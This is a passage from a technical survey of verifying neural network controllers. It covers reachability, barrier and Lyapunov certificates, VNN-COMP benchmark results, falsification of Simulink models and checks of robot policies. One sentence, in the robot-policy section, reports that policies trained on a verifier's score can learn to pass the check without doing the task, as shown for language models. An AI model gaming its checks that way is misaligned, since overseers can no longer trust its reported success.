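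Akinwande and colleagues also used the three plants to compare methods for computing the backward sets. For attitude control, their set of states that could lead to danger was less than 1/2,900 the volume of the set computed by an earlier method, which often ran out of time. Another earlier method, which computes states that are certain to reach the goal, found a usable set for TORA but not for the unicycle or attitude control.

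These times are not comparable with those from the competition, because the group changed the goal and unsafe regions of all three tasks and some of the starting sets and horizons. It also replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover what happens between steps. The difference is most striking for attitude control. CROWN-Reach verified the ARCH version in about three seconds, while the forward method took over an hour and a half with a controller of the same size and a third as many steps. But the ARCH version starts from a set 0.01 wide in each of its six dimensions. Akinwande and colleagues used widths of 0.5 for the three orientation variables and 0.2 for the three rotation rates, so their starting set has a billion times the volume.

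## Checks of a single step: policy queries and certificates

The tools in the ARCH competition follow a closed loop through every control step. Checking a single step avoids the build-up of errors and needs only a general network verifier, which can handle much larger networks. But passing such a check does not guarantee a safe run. Engineers can accept this weaker result or look for a certificate, a function of the state for which a one-step check does imply safety over the whole run.

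### Policy queries

In reinforcement learning, "policy" is the usual word for a controller. A policy query specifies a network c, a box X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The question is whether any input x in X gives an output c(x) in Y.

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser and either drives forward, turns left or turns right. Its neural network scores each action, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must not drive forward. An engineer can take a typical scan of such an obstacle, let each reading vary by the sensor's error, and use a verifier to check whether "forward" gets the highest score for any of the resulting scans.

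The verifier computes bounds on the differences between the scores, and the policy passes if these bounds prove that "left" scores higher than "forward" throughout the box. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier either cuts the box into smaller ones or picks a ReLU neuron and treats its active and inactive cases separately. Cutting the box works well for a handful of inputs, but splitting on neurons is usually better for images. As with the racing car, a box of laser readings contains impossible scans. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may be one of these scans.

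### Collision avoidance, one decision at a time

The best-known policy queries concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. (The ARCH task uses a related system that advises climbs and descents.) *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set of 186 queries, which covers 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One query is whether a network ever advises "clear of conflict", meaning no turn, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

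A controller can pass this query at every step and still cause a collision. Suppose two aircraft are 4 kilometres apart and flying head-on at 200 metres per second each, so that they would meet in ten seconds. The controller of one aircraft alternates between advising a left turn and a right turn, starting with the left, each at 3 degrees per second for one second. It never advises flying straight on, so all ten decisions pass. But the heading swings between 0 and 3 degrees, and after ten seconds the aircraft has moved only 52 metres to the side. If the controller had kept advising the left turn, the aircraft would have moved 512 metres to the side.

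The verifier's answer is correct, but the property it checks is weaker than collision avoidance. An engineer could add a query that forbids reversing the previous advice, but other bad sequences might remain. To rule out all of them, the engineer needs a condition on single steps that provably makes the whole run safe if every step satisfies it.

### From one step to every step

Induction provides such a condition. Suppose a set C contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that one control step from any state in C always ends in C. Then the system remains in C after any number of steps, so it never becomes unsafe. The proof has no time horizon and does not require computing reachable sets.

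A barrier function B describes such a set by its sign, with C consisting of the states where B is zero or positive. For a plant that moves continuously, B has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state in the initial set.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- dB/dt + λB(x) ≥ 0 at every state where B(x) ≥ 0, for some fixed λ > 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the closed-loop system runs. The last condition allows B to fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If a run starts with B = 1, then B is still at least e^(−λt) after t seconds, so the run never enters the region where B is negative.

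A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else in a region around it. dV/dt must be negative everywhere in the region except at the target, so that V always falls as the system moves. For a digital controller, the condition on dV/dt becomes that V is lower after each control step than before it.

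### A cart checked by hand

Take a cart without a pole, whose state is its position p, measured in metres from the middle of the rail, and its speed v. A simple controller sets the acceleration to −p − v, which pulls the cart towards the middle and slows it down:

dp/dt = v

dv/dt = −p − v

A Lyapunov function for this system is

V = 1.5p² + pv + v² = (v + p/2)² + 1.25p²

The form on the right shows that V is positive except when the cart is at rest in the middle. Its rate of change is

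dV/dt = (3p + v)·v + (p + 2v)·(−p − v) = −p² − v²

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so the cart always settles in the middle.

The same function also gives a barrier. Suppose a wall stands just beyond 1 metre on each side. Wherever p is greater than 1 or less than −1, V exceeds 1.25, so the function B = 1.25 − V is negative there. Since dB/dt = p² + v² is never negative, the third barrier condition also holds. A cart that starts at rest at p = 0.9 has V = 1.215 and B = 0.035, so it will never hit a wall. A cart that starts at 0.9 and moves outward at 0.4 metres per second has V = 1.735, so the certificate does not cover it, although it turns back at about 0.97 metres. A certificate can therefore fail to cover safe states, just as an over-approximation can overlap unsafe states that the system never reaches.

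### Why the check is still expensive

The algebra was easy because the controller was a short formula. With a neural network c(p, v) in its place, the rate of change is

dV/dt = 3pv + v² + (p + 2v)·c(p, v)

and nothing cancels. A tool has to cut the region into cells and bound this expression on each one.

Suppose the network computes exactly −p − v, but the tool works only with intervals. On the cell where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between −0.1 and 0.1, the first term is at most 0.18 and the second at most 0.01. The factor p + 2v lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the command between −0.7 and −0.3, so their product is at most −0.06. These bounds add up to 0.13, so the tool can't conclude that V falls, although the true rate is never above −0.16 in this cell. If the tool cuts the cell into quarters, three pass. In the fourth, the upper bound is zero, so the tool has to cut again.

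Cells close to the target are harder still to verify, because dV/dt approaches zero there and a tiny error in the bound makes the proof fail. Verification tools therefore often exclude a small neighbourhood of the target.

If the region is 2 wide in each direction and the cells are 0.1 wide, a plant with n state variables has 20^n cells: 400 for the cart, which has two variables, 160,000 for four variables, 64 million for six and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. A tool can use larger cells where the inequality holds by a wide margin, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with n, as it does when splitting the initial set.

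For some plants, a certificate needs even more pieces than a reachability proof. A reachability tool that divides each of the ARCH quadrotor's six uncertain variables into four needs 4,096 pieces. A certificate has to hold throughout a region of the full state space, including states that no run visits, so all twelve variables must be divided, which gives 16.8 million pieces. However, the work does not grow with the number of control steps, so a certificate method needs no more computation to prove the cart and pole safe over 500 steps than over five.

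### Control problems for general verifiers

VNN-COMP, the competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on, covers neural networks of all kinds. Each question consists of a network, limits on its inputs and conditions on its outputs. In 2025, the seven tools in the final ranking answered questions from 25 benchmarks. The next edition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

Besides ACAS Xu, three of the benchmarks come from control. In cersyve, each network combines a barrier-type certificate with the plant, the controller and the safety limits. The network's input is the plant's state, and its two outputs indicate whether the certificate is consistent with the safety limits and whether the system stays in the certified set. A general verifier can therefore check a certificate without control-specific methods. The queries cover the whole bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover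 only a small neighbourhood of a data point.

LSNC-ReLU concerns a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each query covers a ring-shaped region, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which excludes the target. The designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. The proof therefore applies only to this network, and extending it to the original equations would also require a bound on the difference between the two.

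LinearizeNN uses the image-based taxiing controller by Katz and colleagues, joined to the generator that produces the runway images. The inputs are two state variables and two random inputs that vary the image. Each query checks whether the steering command stays within a fixed distance of a linear formula over a small region of these inputs. If it does, a reachability tool can replace the network with the formula plus an error term, which makes the single-step check part of a multi-step proof.

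The next table shows how many instances each tool solved with a proof or a counterexample. A dash means that Kaulen and colleagues list no result.

| Tool | ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | cersyve (2–6 inputs) | LinearizeNN (4 inputs) | LSNC-ReLU (6 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 of 186 | 12 of 12 | 60 of 60 | 80 of 80 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 10 | 60 | – |
| nnenum | 186 | – | 60 | – |
| PyRAT | 185 | 8 | 60 | – |
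| CORA | 183 | 11, plus one wrong answer | 60 | – |
| SobolBox | 161, plus one wrong answer | 6 | 60 | – |
| NNV | 110 | 3 | 41 | – |

α,β-CROWN, which also won the competition overall, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with splitting. Its team proposed LSNC-ReLU and is the only one with a result on it. The team also reports that a new method for discarding parts of the search can more than halve the running time for neural Lyapunov functions.

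The number of inputs to a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image benchmarks have far more inputs than the control ones: 3,072 for small colour photographs, 150,528 for the image classifier VGG-16, and about 1.2 million for a benchmark from the company Collins Aerospace. Yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. Two tools solved all six Collins Aerospace instances, but every answer was a counterexample, so no tool proved a property of a network with a million inputs there. In cersyve, by contrast, NeuralSAT left two of twelve instances unsolved, although the networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

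### Which benchmarks separate the tools

A benchmark can only rank tools if some of them solve instances that others can't, and ACAS Xu now barely separates the leading tools. The first attempts at its queries took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2025 the tools had 116 seconds per query, and five of the seven solved at least 98 per cent of the queries. The tools have improved, but we can't tell from the few queries that still separate these five which method would do better on a harder controller.

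LinearizeNN separates the tools even less, since six of the seven solved every instance. One of the six was SobolBox, which samples the network's inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a property as true if it detects no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. They were enough for full marks because the property holds in 59 of the 60 instances, and a benchmark with so few false properties can't distinguish unsound answers from proofs.

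The results on cersyve are more informative, mainly because the tools differed on the six instances with valid certificates. α,β-CROWN and CORA proved all six, NeuralSAT four, PyRAT two, and SobolBox and NNV none. The tools differed much less on the six instances with invalid certificates, where four of the six tools found every counterexample. But with only twelve instances, each one changes a tool's score by eight percentage points.

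Kaulen and colleagues also include a benchmark called Relusplitter, whose designers complain that many existing instances are either too easy or too hard. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to analyse. It targets neurons that never switch within the given input box, because verifiers can treat those as linear. One identity that makes this possible is

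z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

The left side is a linear term. The right side has the same value but contains two neurons that switch when z passes t. The program started from instances of ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the resulting benchmark, PyRAT 35 per cent and nnenum 11 per cent, although all three had solved nearly all of ACAS Xu. Some of the drop comes from the image networks. Rewriting separates the tools well, but the added difficulty is artificial, and developers could make a tool undo it without improving how well the tool verifies controllers.

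Marzari and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning policies. They compared running times on one ACAS Xu property and on queries about policies for other tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft on the moon. Many tools took similar times on the ACAS Xu property, but their times diverged on the other tasks. Tools based on bound propagation outpaced exact solvers as the number of queries grew.

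Their survey also gives figures for a harder query, in which the tool has to map the whole region of inputs that lead to a forbidden action. Such a map can show engineers where to retrain the policy or when to override it. PREMAP uses bound propagation to compute part of the region. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling and accept an error, at most 0.5 per cent in these tests. Each entry shows the share of the region the tool covered and the time it took.

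| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Moon landing | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Joining another aircraft in formation | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

On collision avoidance, the three tools cover almost the same share, and both sampling tools finish in under a second. On the formation task, the three tools' coverage differs by up to 11 percentage points. Of the two sampling tools, ε-ProVe is about five times as fast on the moon landing, and RF-ProVe is about four times as fast on the formation task. Testing only collision avoidance would therefore give little basis for choosing between them.

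All of these tests concern single decisions. Marzari and colleagues write that multi-step verification lacks standardised benchmarks because dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time are difficult to model. The ARCH suite is an exception, but it is small. There is still no multi-step counterpart to VNN-COMP, with standard file formats and a wide range of plants.

### Bound propagation for barrier functions

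Checking a neural barrier function is harder than checking a classifier, because the third barrier condition contains dB/dt. For a plant with dx/dt = f(x), dB/dt is calculated by multiplying the slope of the network B in each direction by the plant's speed in that direction, then adding the results. Ordinary bound propagation bounds a network's outputs but not its slopes. Earlier tools often passed the whole inequality to a general solver for nonlinear formulas, which becomes very slow as the network grows.

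Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended bound propagation to slopes. The products need an additional step. If a slope s is at least s₀ and a speed w is at least w₀, then (s − s₀)(w − w₀) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

s·w ≥ s₀·w + w₀·s − s₀·w₀

The right side has no product of two unknowns, so the tool can replace s and w with their linear bounds to get a linear lower bound for the whole inequality.

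The tool uses simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, instead of boxes. A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest value at a corner, and an n-dimensional simplex has only n + 1 corners, while a box has 2^n. If the bounds on a simplex are inconclusive, the tool cuts it in half across its longest edge and repeats the check on each half.

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems and proved the certificate valid in every case, using an ordinary desktop computer with an older graphics card. On the two systems where they could compare it with dReal, a general nonlinear solver, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two other systems, including one whose certificate network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The new method verified that network in 145 seconds.

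Dimension still made a large difference. The slowest proof, apparently the one for the cart and pole with its four state variables, took 36 minutes and about three million simplices. The other five each needed at most about 25,000. The requirement for the cart and pole was also mild, since the cart only has to stay within 2 metres of the middle and nothing is required of the pole. The inequalities cover only pole angles up to 30 degrees, and the published conditions do not force B to be negative at that limit, so a run in which the pole falls further could leave the region the proof covers.

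### A safe command and a safe controller

For the cart and pole, Vertovec and colleagues also use a different barrier condition from the one above, requiring that at every state in the certified set some permitted force satisfies the inequality. Meeting this condition proves that a safe controller exists, but not that a particular neural network is safe. Engineers use such certificates in safety filters, which pass on the network's command when it satisfies the inequality and replace it when it doesn't.

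Spacecraft docking, the ARCH task that no tool has fully verified, shows how much these two results can differ. The specification is a speed limit of 0.2 + 0.002054r metres per second at distance r from the target. A natural barrier function is the limit minus the current speed. Within 150 metres the limit is at most 0.508 metres per second, so as the spacecraft approaches, the limit falls by at most 0.00104 metres per second each second. In the standard linear equations for two spacecraft in neighbouring orbits, the relative pull of gravity can increase the speed by at most 0.00048 metres per second each second. Another term in these equations changes the direction of the velocity but not the speed. A spacecraft at the limit therefore needs to brake by at most about 0.0015 metres per second each second. For a mass of 12 kilograms this takes a force of 0.018 newtons, less than the weight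 of a two-gram coin.

So a few lines of arithmetic show that a safe command exists at every state in this region, provided the thrusters can push at least this hard. With this barrier function, the competition's question of whether a given network brakes in time becomes a policy query, which asks whether the network applies at least the required braking force at every state where the speed equals the limit. These states form a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional state space. A digital controller would also need a small margin, because it holds each command until the next reading. If the network failed the query at a state that the spacecraft never reaches, the system might still be safe, but proving it would require a better barrier function.

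### Systems with random disturbances

Certificates can also deal with random disturbances such as gusts of wind. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, study plants whose motion includes continuous random noise. The goal is to prove that the system reaches a target region before any unsafe state, with at least a given probability. Their certificate V has to satisfy four conditions:

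- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target and unsafe regions, V falls on average.

Together these conditions ensure that the probability of failure is at most 1/β. Suppose a run reaches an unsafe state with probability q. Since V is at least β there and never negative elsewhere, its average value would be at least qβ. But V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so qβ can't exceed 1. To prove a success probability of 99 per cent, V therefore has to be at least 100 at unsafe states, compared with at most 1 at the start.

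Many earlier methods trained a certificate on sampled states, verified it afterwards, and had to restart training if verification failed. Kong and colleagues instead build the bounds into the training. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell, and adjust the network to reduce the sum of these violations. Once the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. The method can also train the controller at the same time to make it easier to certify. Similarly, in the ARCH navigation task, training on sets of states made verification much faster.

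The method limits the number of cells by regularly splitting those with the largest violations and merging neighbouring ones. It is still practical only up to about five state variables. That is more than in comparable earlier work on continuous random noise, in which Kong and colleagues found only examples with two state variables.

For larger systems, they dropped the cells and trained on random samples of states, adjusting only the last layer of the network. This makes training a linear program, which can be solved with very many samples. The method worked for systems with ten state variables, but its guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set of states that a random sample would rarely hit.

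In high dimensions, such a set can be wide even if its volume is tiny. Suppose the samples are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional box. A smaller box a quarter as wide in each direction contains only about a millionth of the volume, so if up to a millionth of the states violate the conditions, the violations could fill a region that size. If the system often passes through that region, the bound on the probability of failure no longer holds. Drawing more samples shrinks the volume of the exceptional set, but in ten dimensions the width shrinks only as the tenth root of the volume.

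### When a hundred variables are easier than two

All of these limits are for a tool that has no helpful information about the plant. Some plants are monotone, meaning that raising a state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. The dimension of such a plant has little effect on how hard it is to verify.

Consider 100 rooms in a row, each with a heater controlled by the same neural network c, which reads only that room's temperature. In each one-minute step, every room exchanges a little heat with its neighbours:

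new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + 0.05(Tᵢ₋₁ − Tᵢ) + 0.05(Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ) + c(Tᵢ)

A warmer neighbour always makes room i warmer. Each extra degree in room i itself raises its next temperature by 0.9 degrees, plus the change in heating. The building is therefore monotone if the heating never drops by more than 0.9 degrees per minute for each degree of warming. A verifier can check this condition on a network with a single input, and one check covers all 100 rooms.

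Suppose every room starts between 15 and 25 degrees. Because the system is monotone, every run stays between the run that starts with all rooms at 15 and the run that starts with all rooms at 25, in every room and at every step. Two simulations, with rounding errors taken into account, therefore enclose all runs from a 100-dimensional initial set. The bounds are the tightest possible for each room because both extreme runs can happen. Splitting each room's temperature range in two would instead have produced 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰.

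The rotating square from the beginning has only two variables, yet the same kind of upright box grew 1,024-fold in 20 steps. Rotation is not monotone, because raising one coordinate can lower the other. The cart checked by hand isn't monotone either, since moving it to the right makes the controller push it to the left. The ARCH tool immrax extends the idea to plants like these, but the resulting bounds are not exact and can grow over time.

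## Industrial simulation models and robot policies

Every proof so far relied on equations of motion that a tool could bound. Engineers in industry often have only a simulation program, and there may be no accurate enough equations for a robot hand that picks up a cup. Researchers who work on such tasks mostly search for failures or score one run at a time. Some instead train a neural network to imitate the plant, because verification tools can analyse a network.

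### Nine industrial systems

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2022), Song, Lyu and colleagues collected nine control systems from seven industrial domains and trained neural controllers for them. They considered the ARCH tasks of the time too simple and too far from industrial use. Companies keep most of their models secret, so the researchers took the systems from research papers and from toolboxes for the engineering program MATLAB. All nine run in Simulink, a MATLAB-based environment where engineers build models by connecting blocks that each do a small calculation.

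| System | What the controller has to do | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car in front | 297 |
| Lane keeping | Keep a car in the centre of its lane | 427 |
| Parking | Park a car on a target spot | 224 |
| Chemical reactor | Move the reactor to a new conversion rate | 316 |
| Rocket | Land on a target position | 175 |
| Engine fuel control | Hold the ratio of air to fuel | 281 |
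| Wind turbine | Keep key components at demanded values | 161 |
| Steam condenser | Hold the pressure | 56 |
| Water tank | Hold the water level | 919 |

The number of blocks measures a model's size, but it may not indicate how hard a proof would be. The water tank model, for example, is the largest but has one of the simplest tasks.

Each system came with a conventional controller, and the group trained neural replacements by reinforcement learning. The fuel controller, for example, earned more reward the closer it kept the ratio to its target and was penalized if the error passed a threshold. The group tried several training algorithms, including DDPG and TD3 from the racing car study, and tested one to four neural controllers per system, 23 in total.

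In 100 simulations with random inputs, the conventional controllers met the strict safety requirements at least as well as the neural ones on seven of the nine systems. The neural controllers did better on the steam condenser and the water tank, where the conventional controllers briefly overshot their targets.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Random inputs rarely find a rare failure, so the group also used tools that search for one. In the cruise control task, the tool chooses how the car in front accelerates and brakes over 50 seconds. After each simulation it computes a margin:

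margin = the smallest value of (distance − safe distance) during the run

A negative margin means the controller has violated the specification. An optimisation method starts with random inputs, compares their margins and proposes new inputs that should give smaller margins. It uses only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need the equations.

Song and colleagues used two tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, each with two optimisation methods. They ran 30 searches per method on every controller, with up to 300 simulations per search. The next table shows, for some of the controllers, how many of the 30 searches found a violation. The neural controllers are named after their training algorithms.

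| Controller | Breach, Nelder-Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
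| Reactor, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The searches found violations for eight of the nine conventional controllers and at least 11 of the 23 neural ones. Some violations were trivial to find. For example, both neural parking controllers failed in the first simulation of every search.

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for neural controllers. The PPO fuel controller results support this, since both S-TaLiRo methods missed a fault that Nelder-Mead found every time. The reactor results are harder to interpret. Up to 36,000 simulations of each of its three neural controllers found no fault, and the experiment can't show whether the methods failed or there was no fault to find.

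The group also combined conventional and neural controllers, and on the reactor a combination could do worse than the better of its two controllers. Up to 11 of 30 searches falsified a hybrid that switched between the controllers depending on the situation. All 30 searches with SOAR falsified a hybrid that picked a controller at random every second, but no search falsified one that picked every tenth of a second. Switching creates a new closed loop, which may be unsafe even if one of the controllers is safe on its own.

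### Why a simulator does not allow a proof

One bad run is enough to show that a controller violates its specification, but a proof of correctness has to cover every possible run, including those nobody has simulated. Simulating one input gives the margin by which the controller meets its specification for that input only, and the margin could be negative for nearby inputs.

Sampling could prove safety if we knew how fast the margin can change. Suppose changing the input by some amount never changes the margin by more than L times that amount. A run with margin m then proves that every input within m/L of the tested one is safe too. A black-box simulator provides m but not L, and testing more points gives only a lower bound on L.

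Even knowing L would not help much. The front car's acceleration can be described by ten numbers, one for each five-second stretch, with each varying over a range of 4 metres per second squared. If L is 10 and every run has a margin of 2 metres, each run covers a range of 0.4 in every number, so covering all inputs takes ten values per number, or 10¹⁰ runs. In some of the group's searches a simulation took about 1.4 seconds, and at that speed all the runs would take about 440 years.

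The obstacle is often the model's format. A Simulink model contains equations, but they are spread over hundreds of blocks. The ARCH suite also has a cruise control task, with six state variables and written-out equations, and verification tools verify it in seconds. But that task is also easier than the one Song and colleagues gave the search tools, because it fixes how the front car brakes and varies only the starting state.

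### What "verification" means for robot policies

Robots that handle objects increasingly run on vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways to verify such policies. It uses "verifier" for anything that takes a robot's behaviour and its context and returns a score. Very few of these verifiers prove anything that holds for every starting state.

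| Check | What it examines | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Success test | The final state of one run | This run ended in the goal state |
| Learned judge | Images or video of one run | A network rates this run as successful |
| Runtime monitor | A run in progress | No violation so far, or none predicted soon |
| Closed-loop proof | All runs from the initial set | Every run of the modelled system meets the specification |

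Simulation benchmarks typically test whether a robot completed its task. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, defines each task's goal as a condition on the simulator's state and reports the share of runs that meet it. This test needs the exact position of every object, which is available in simulation but has to be estimated on a real robot. Most such tests also don't check how the robot reached the goal, so a robot that drops a cup and then puts it in the right place still passes.

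A policy that succeeds in every test run can still fail in use. If it succeeds in 500 out of 500 randomly drawn runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. At 1,000 attempts a day, a rate of 0.6 per cent would mean an average of six failures daily. This bound applies only to attempts drawn the same way as the test runs.

On real robots, a second network often evaluates the run. *GVL*, a method in the survey, gives a general vision-language model the frames of a run in shuffled order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. Such a model takes few resources to run and works for many tasks, but it can be wrong in situations unlike its training data. Wan and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which verifiers that need fewer resources, run faster and are easier to query tend to give scores that are less informative about the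 task.

Training a policy on a verifier's score adds the risk that the policy learns to satisfy the check without doing the task. According to the survey, researchers have shown this for success checks on language models solving reasoning problems, but not yet on robots.

A runtime monitor checks the robot's behaviour during operation. Many monitors use the same kind of margin as the falsification tools. If the gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table, closing at 0.1 metres gives a positive margin and closing at 0.3 metres a negative one. The survey describes a method by Lindemann and colleagues that predicts the rest of the run and uses conformal prediction to put an error range around the predicted margin. The monitor can then warn of a violation several steps ahead, with a chosen probability of being right. That probability holds only if the calibration runs and the later runs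 come from the same distribution, which may no longer be true once engineers retrain the policy.

### Proving the plan and leaving the policy unproved

The formal methods in the survey mostly avoid analysing the policy. Reachability-based trajectory design, for example, computes in advance which states a robot could reach, allowing for tracking errors, during each of a family of short planned movements. Every movement ends with the robot braking to a stop. At run time, the planner may choose only movements whose reachable states miss all obstacles. If no movement qualifies, the robot completes the last approved one and stops.

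In simulations with recorded human motion, Thumm and Althoff applied a similar idea to a robot arm that learns next to a person. Their safety layer allows an action only if the arm could still stop completely before the person could enter its range.

With such a layer, the size of the network no longer matters, because the layer would keep the robot just as safe if the policy acted at random. This makes it the most practical way to get a formal guarantee for a very large policy. But the guarantee only covers requirements that have a safe fallback, such as avoiding collisions by stopping. It does not prove that the robot will finish its task, and stopping is not safe for a walking robot in mid-stride or a drone in the air.

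The survey also warns about neural networks used as barrier functions. One such network, built by So and colleagues, approximates a value function. Their safety theorem holds for the exact value function, so the network needs a separate check, which their experiments did not include.

### Why contact is difficult

A robot that grasps, pushes or walks keeps making and breaking contact, and its equations of motion change each time. Each possible contact doubles the number of combinations, called modes. Four feet give 2⁴ = 16 modes. If a foot on the ground can either grip or slide, each foot has three possible states, which gives 3⁴ = 81 modes. A hand with ten possible contact points has 1,024 modes, or 59,049 with sliding.

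The tool only has to handle modes that some state in its current set could be in, just as the racing car's tool only had to branch on rays near a corner. But it still branches often, because the timing is uncertain. If a foot comes down at 1 metre per second and its height is known to within a centimetre, the landing time is uncertain by 10 milliseconds. During this time the foot is either still falling at 1 metre per second or already standing still, with no possible speed in between.

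A single box around both cases, foot landed and foot still in the air, would include states in which the foot has reached the ground but is still moving down at full speed. The tool can instead follow the two cases separately until the foot has certainly landed and then merge them, but merging makes the set looser. If the tool never merges them, the branches multiply with each uncertain landing, as they did with the racing car's ambiguous rays.

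Pushing an object slowly across a table is easier. If the pusher is a distance g from a block and moves a distance d towards it, the block moves by

max(0, d − g)

provided it stops when the pusher stops. This is exactly what a ReLU neuron computes, so a small network can represent this contact without any branching between modes. A landing is different because the speed jumps. A network whose output is continuous can only imitate a jump with a very steep slope, and steep slopes loosen the bounds. If the network spreads a jump of 1 metre per second over 1 millimetre of height, an uncertainty of a tenth of a millimetre becomes an uncertainty of 0.1 metres per second.

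### Replacing the plant with a network

When the plant is a neural network, the controller and plant together form one larger network for each control step, and k steps are k copies of that network joined end to end. A general network verifier can bound the whole chain. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) used this approach to train controllers that α,β-CROWN could prove safe for a fixed number of steps.

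Training starts with proofs over short horizons and gradually moves to longer ones. Computing bounds over a long chain takes a lot of memory, so the method cuts the chain into segments and uses the bounds at the end of each segment as the starting set for the next. This loosens the bounds, but training favours controller behaviour that keeps them tight. If parts of the starting region remain unproved, the method trains additional controllers for those parts and selects a controller based on where the run starts.

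The next table shows how many steps the controllers stay safe from every starting point in the starting region. The last column gives the best result among existing methods for safe reinforcement learning.

| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
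| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The tenfold advantage in lane following is partly due to how Wu and colleagues score controllers. One existing method produced a controller that was provably safe for all 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of the starting region, but it scores only 7 because a small remainder fails earlier. The difference is more substantial for the quadrotor in three dimensions, where the best existing controller was provably safe for 15 steps from 41 per cent of the region and most of the others were not provably safe from any of it.

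The proofs cover only a small part of each task. The quadrotor proof, for example, covers 3 per cent of a full 500-step run. None of ten million sampled starts led to a violation during the full run, which is encouraging but does not prove that violations are impossible. In lane following, the verified controller's reward was also much lower than that of the best alternative, at 214 compared with 383. On the other tasks, the reward was only slightly lower or no lower.

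### Seventy-two state variables

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, went to much larger plants. Their tool can process equations as well as learned models, and it describes the set of possible states as

c + Az + I

where c is the centre, z stands for the uncertain starting values and time, the matrix A records how each state variable depends on them, and I is a box that contains all remaining errors. The tool passes this description to the network without first reducing it to separate intervals, so it keeps track of which commands go with which states. Some earlier tools, including CROWN-Reach, discard this information at each control step. The matrix has about n² entries for n state variables, whereas a full quadratic description would need about n³, which is over 370,000 for n = 72. A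 graphics processor can handle the smaller matrices quickly.

| Plant | State variables | Horizon | Size of the computed set compared with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with ten joints | 40 | 100 steps, 1 second | 1.8 to 2.0 times as wide at the hand |
| Six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces | 72 | 100 steps, 2 seconds | 1.37 times as large on average in the position variables |

The six-quadrotor computation took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 for one quadrotor. The tool succeeded without splitting the starting set because the set was small, with perturbations of only 0.05. Cutting each of the 36 positions and velocities in two would have produced 69 billion pieces, too many to process. For the arm, cutting the set into 512 pieces reduced the excess to about 1.5 times the sampled width and took less than half a second.

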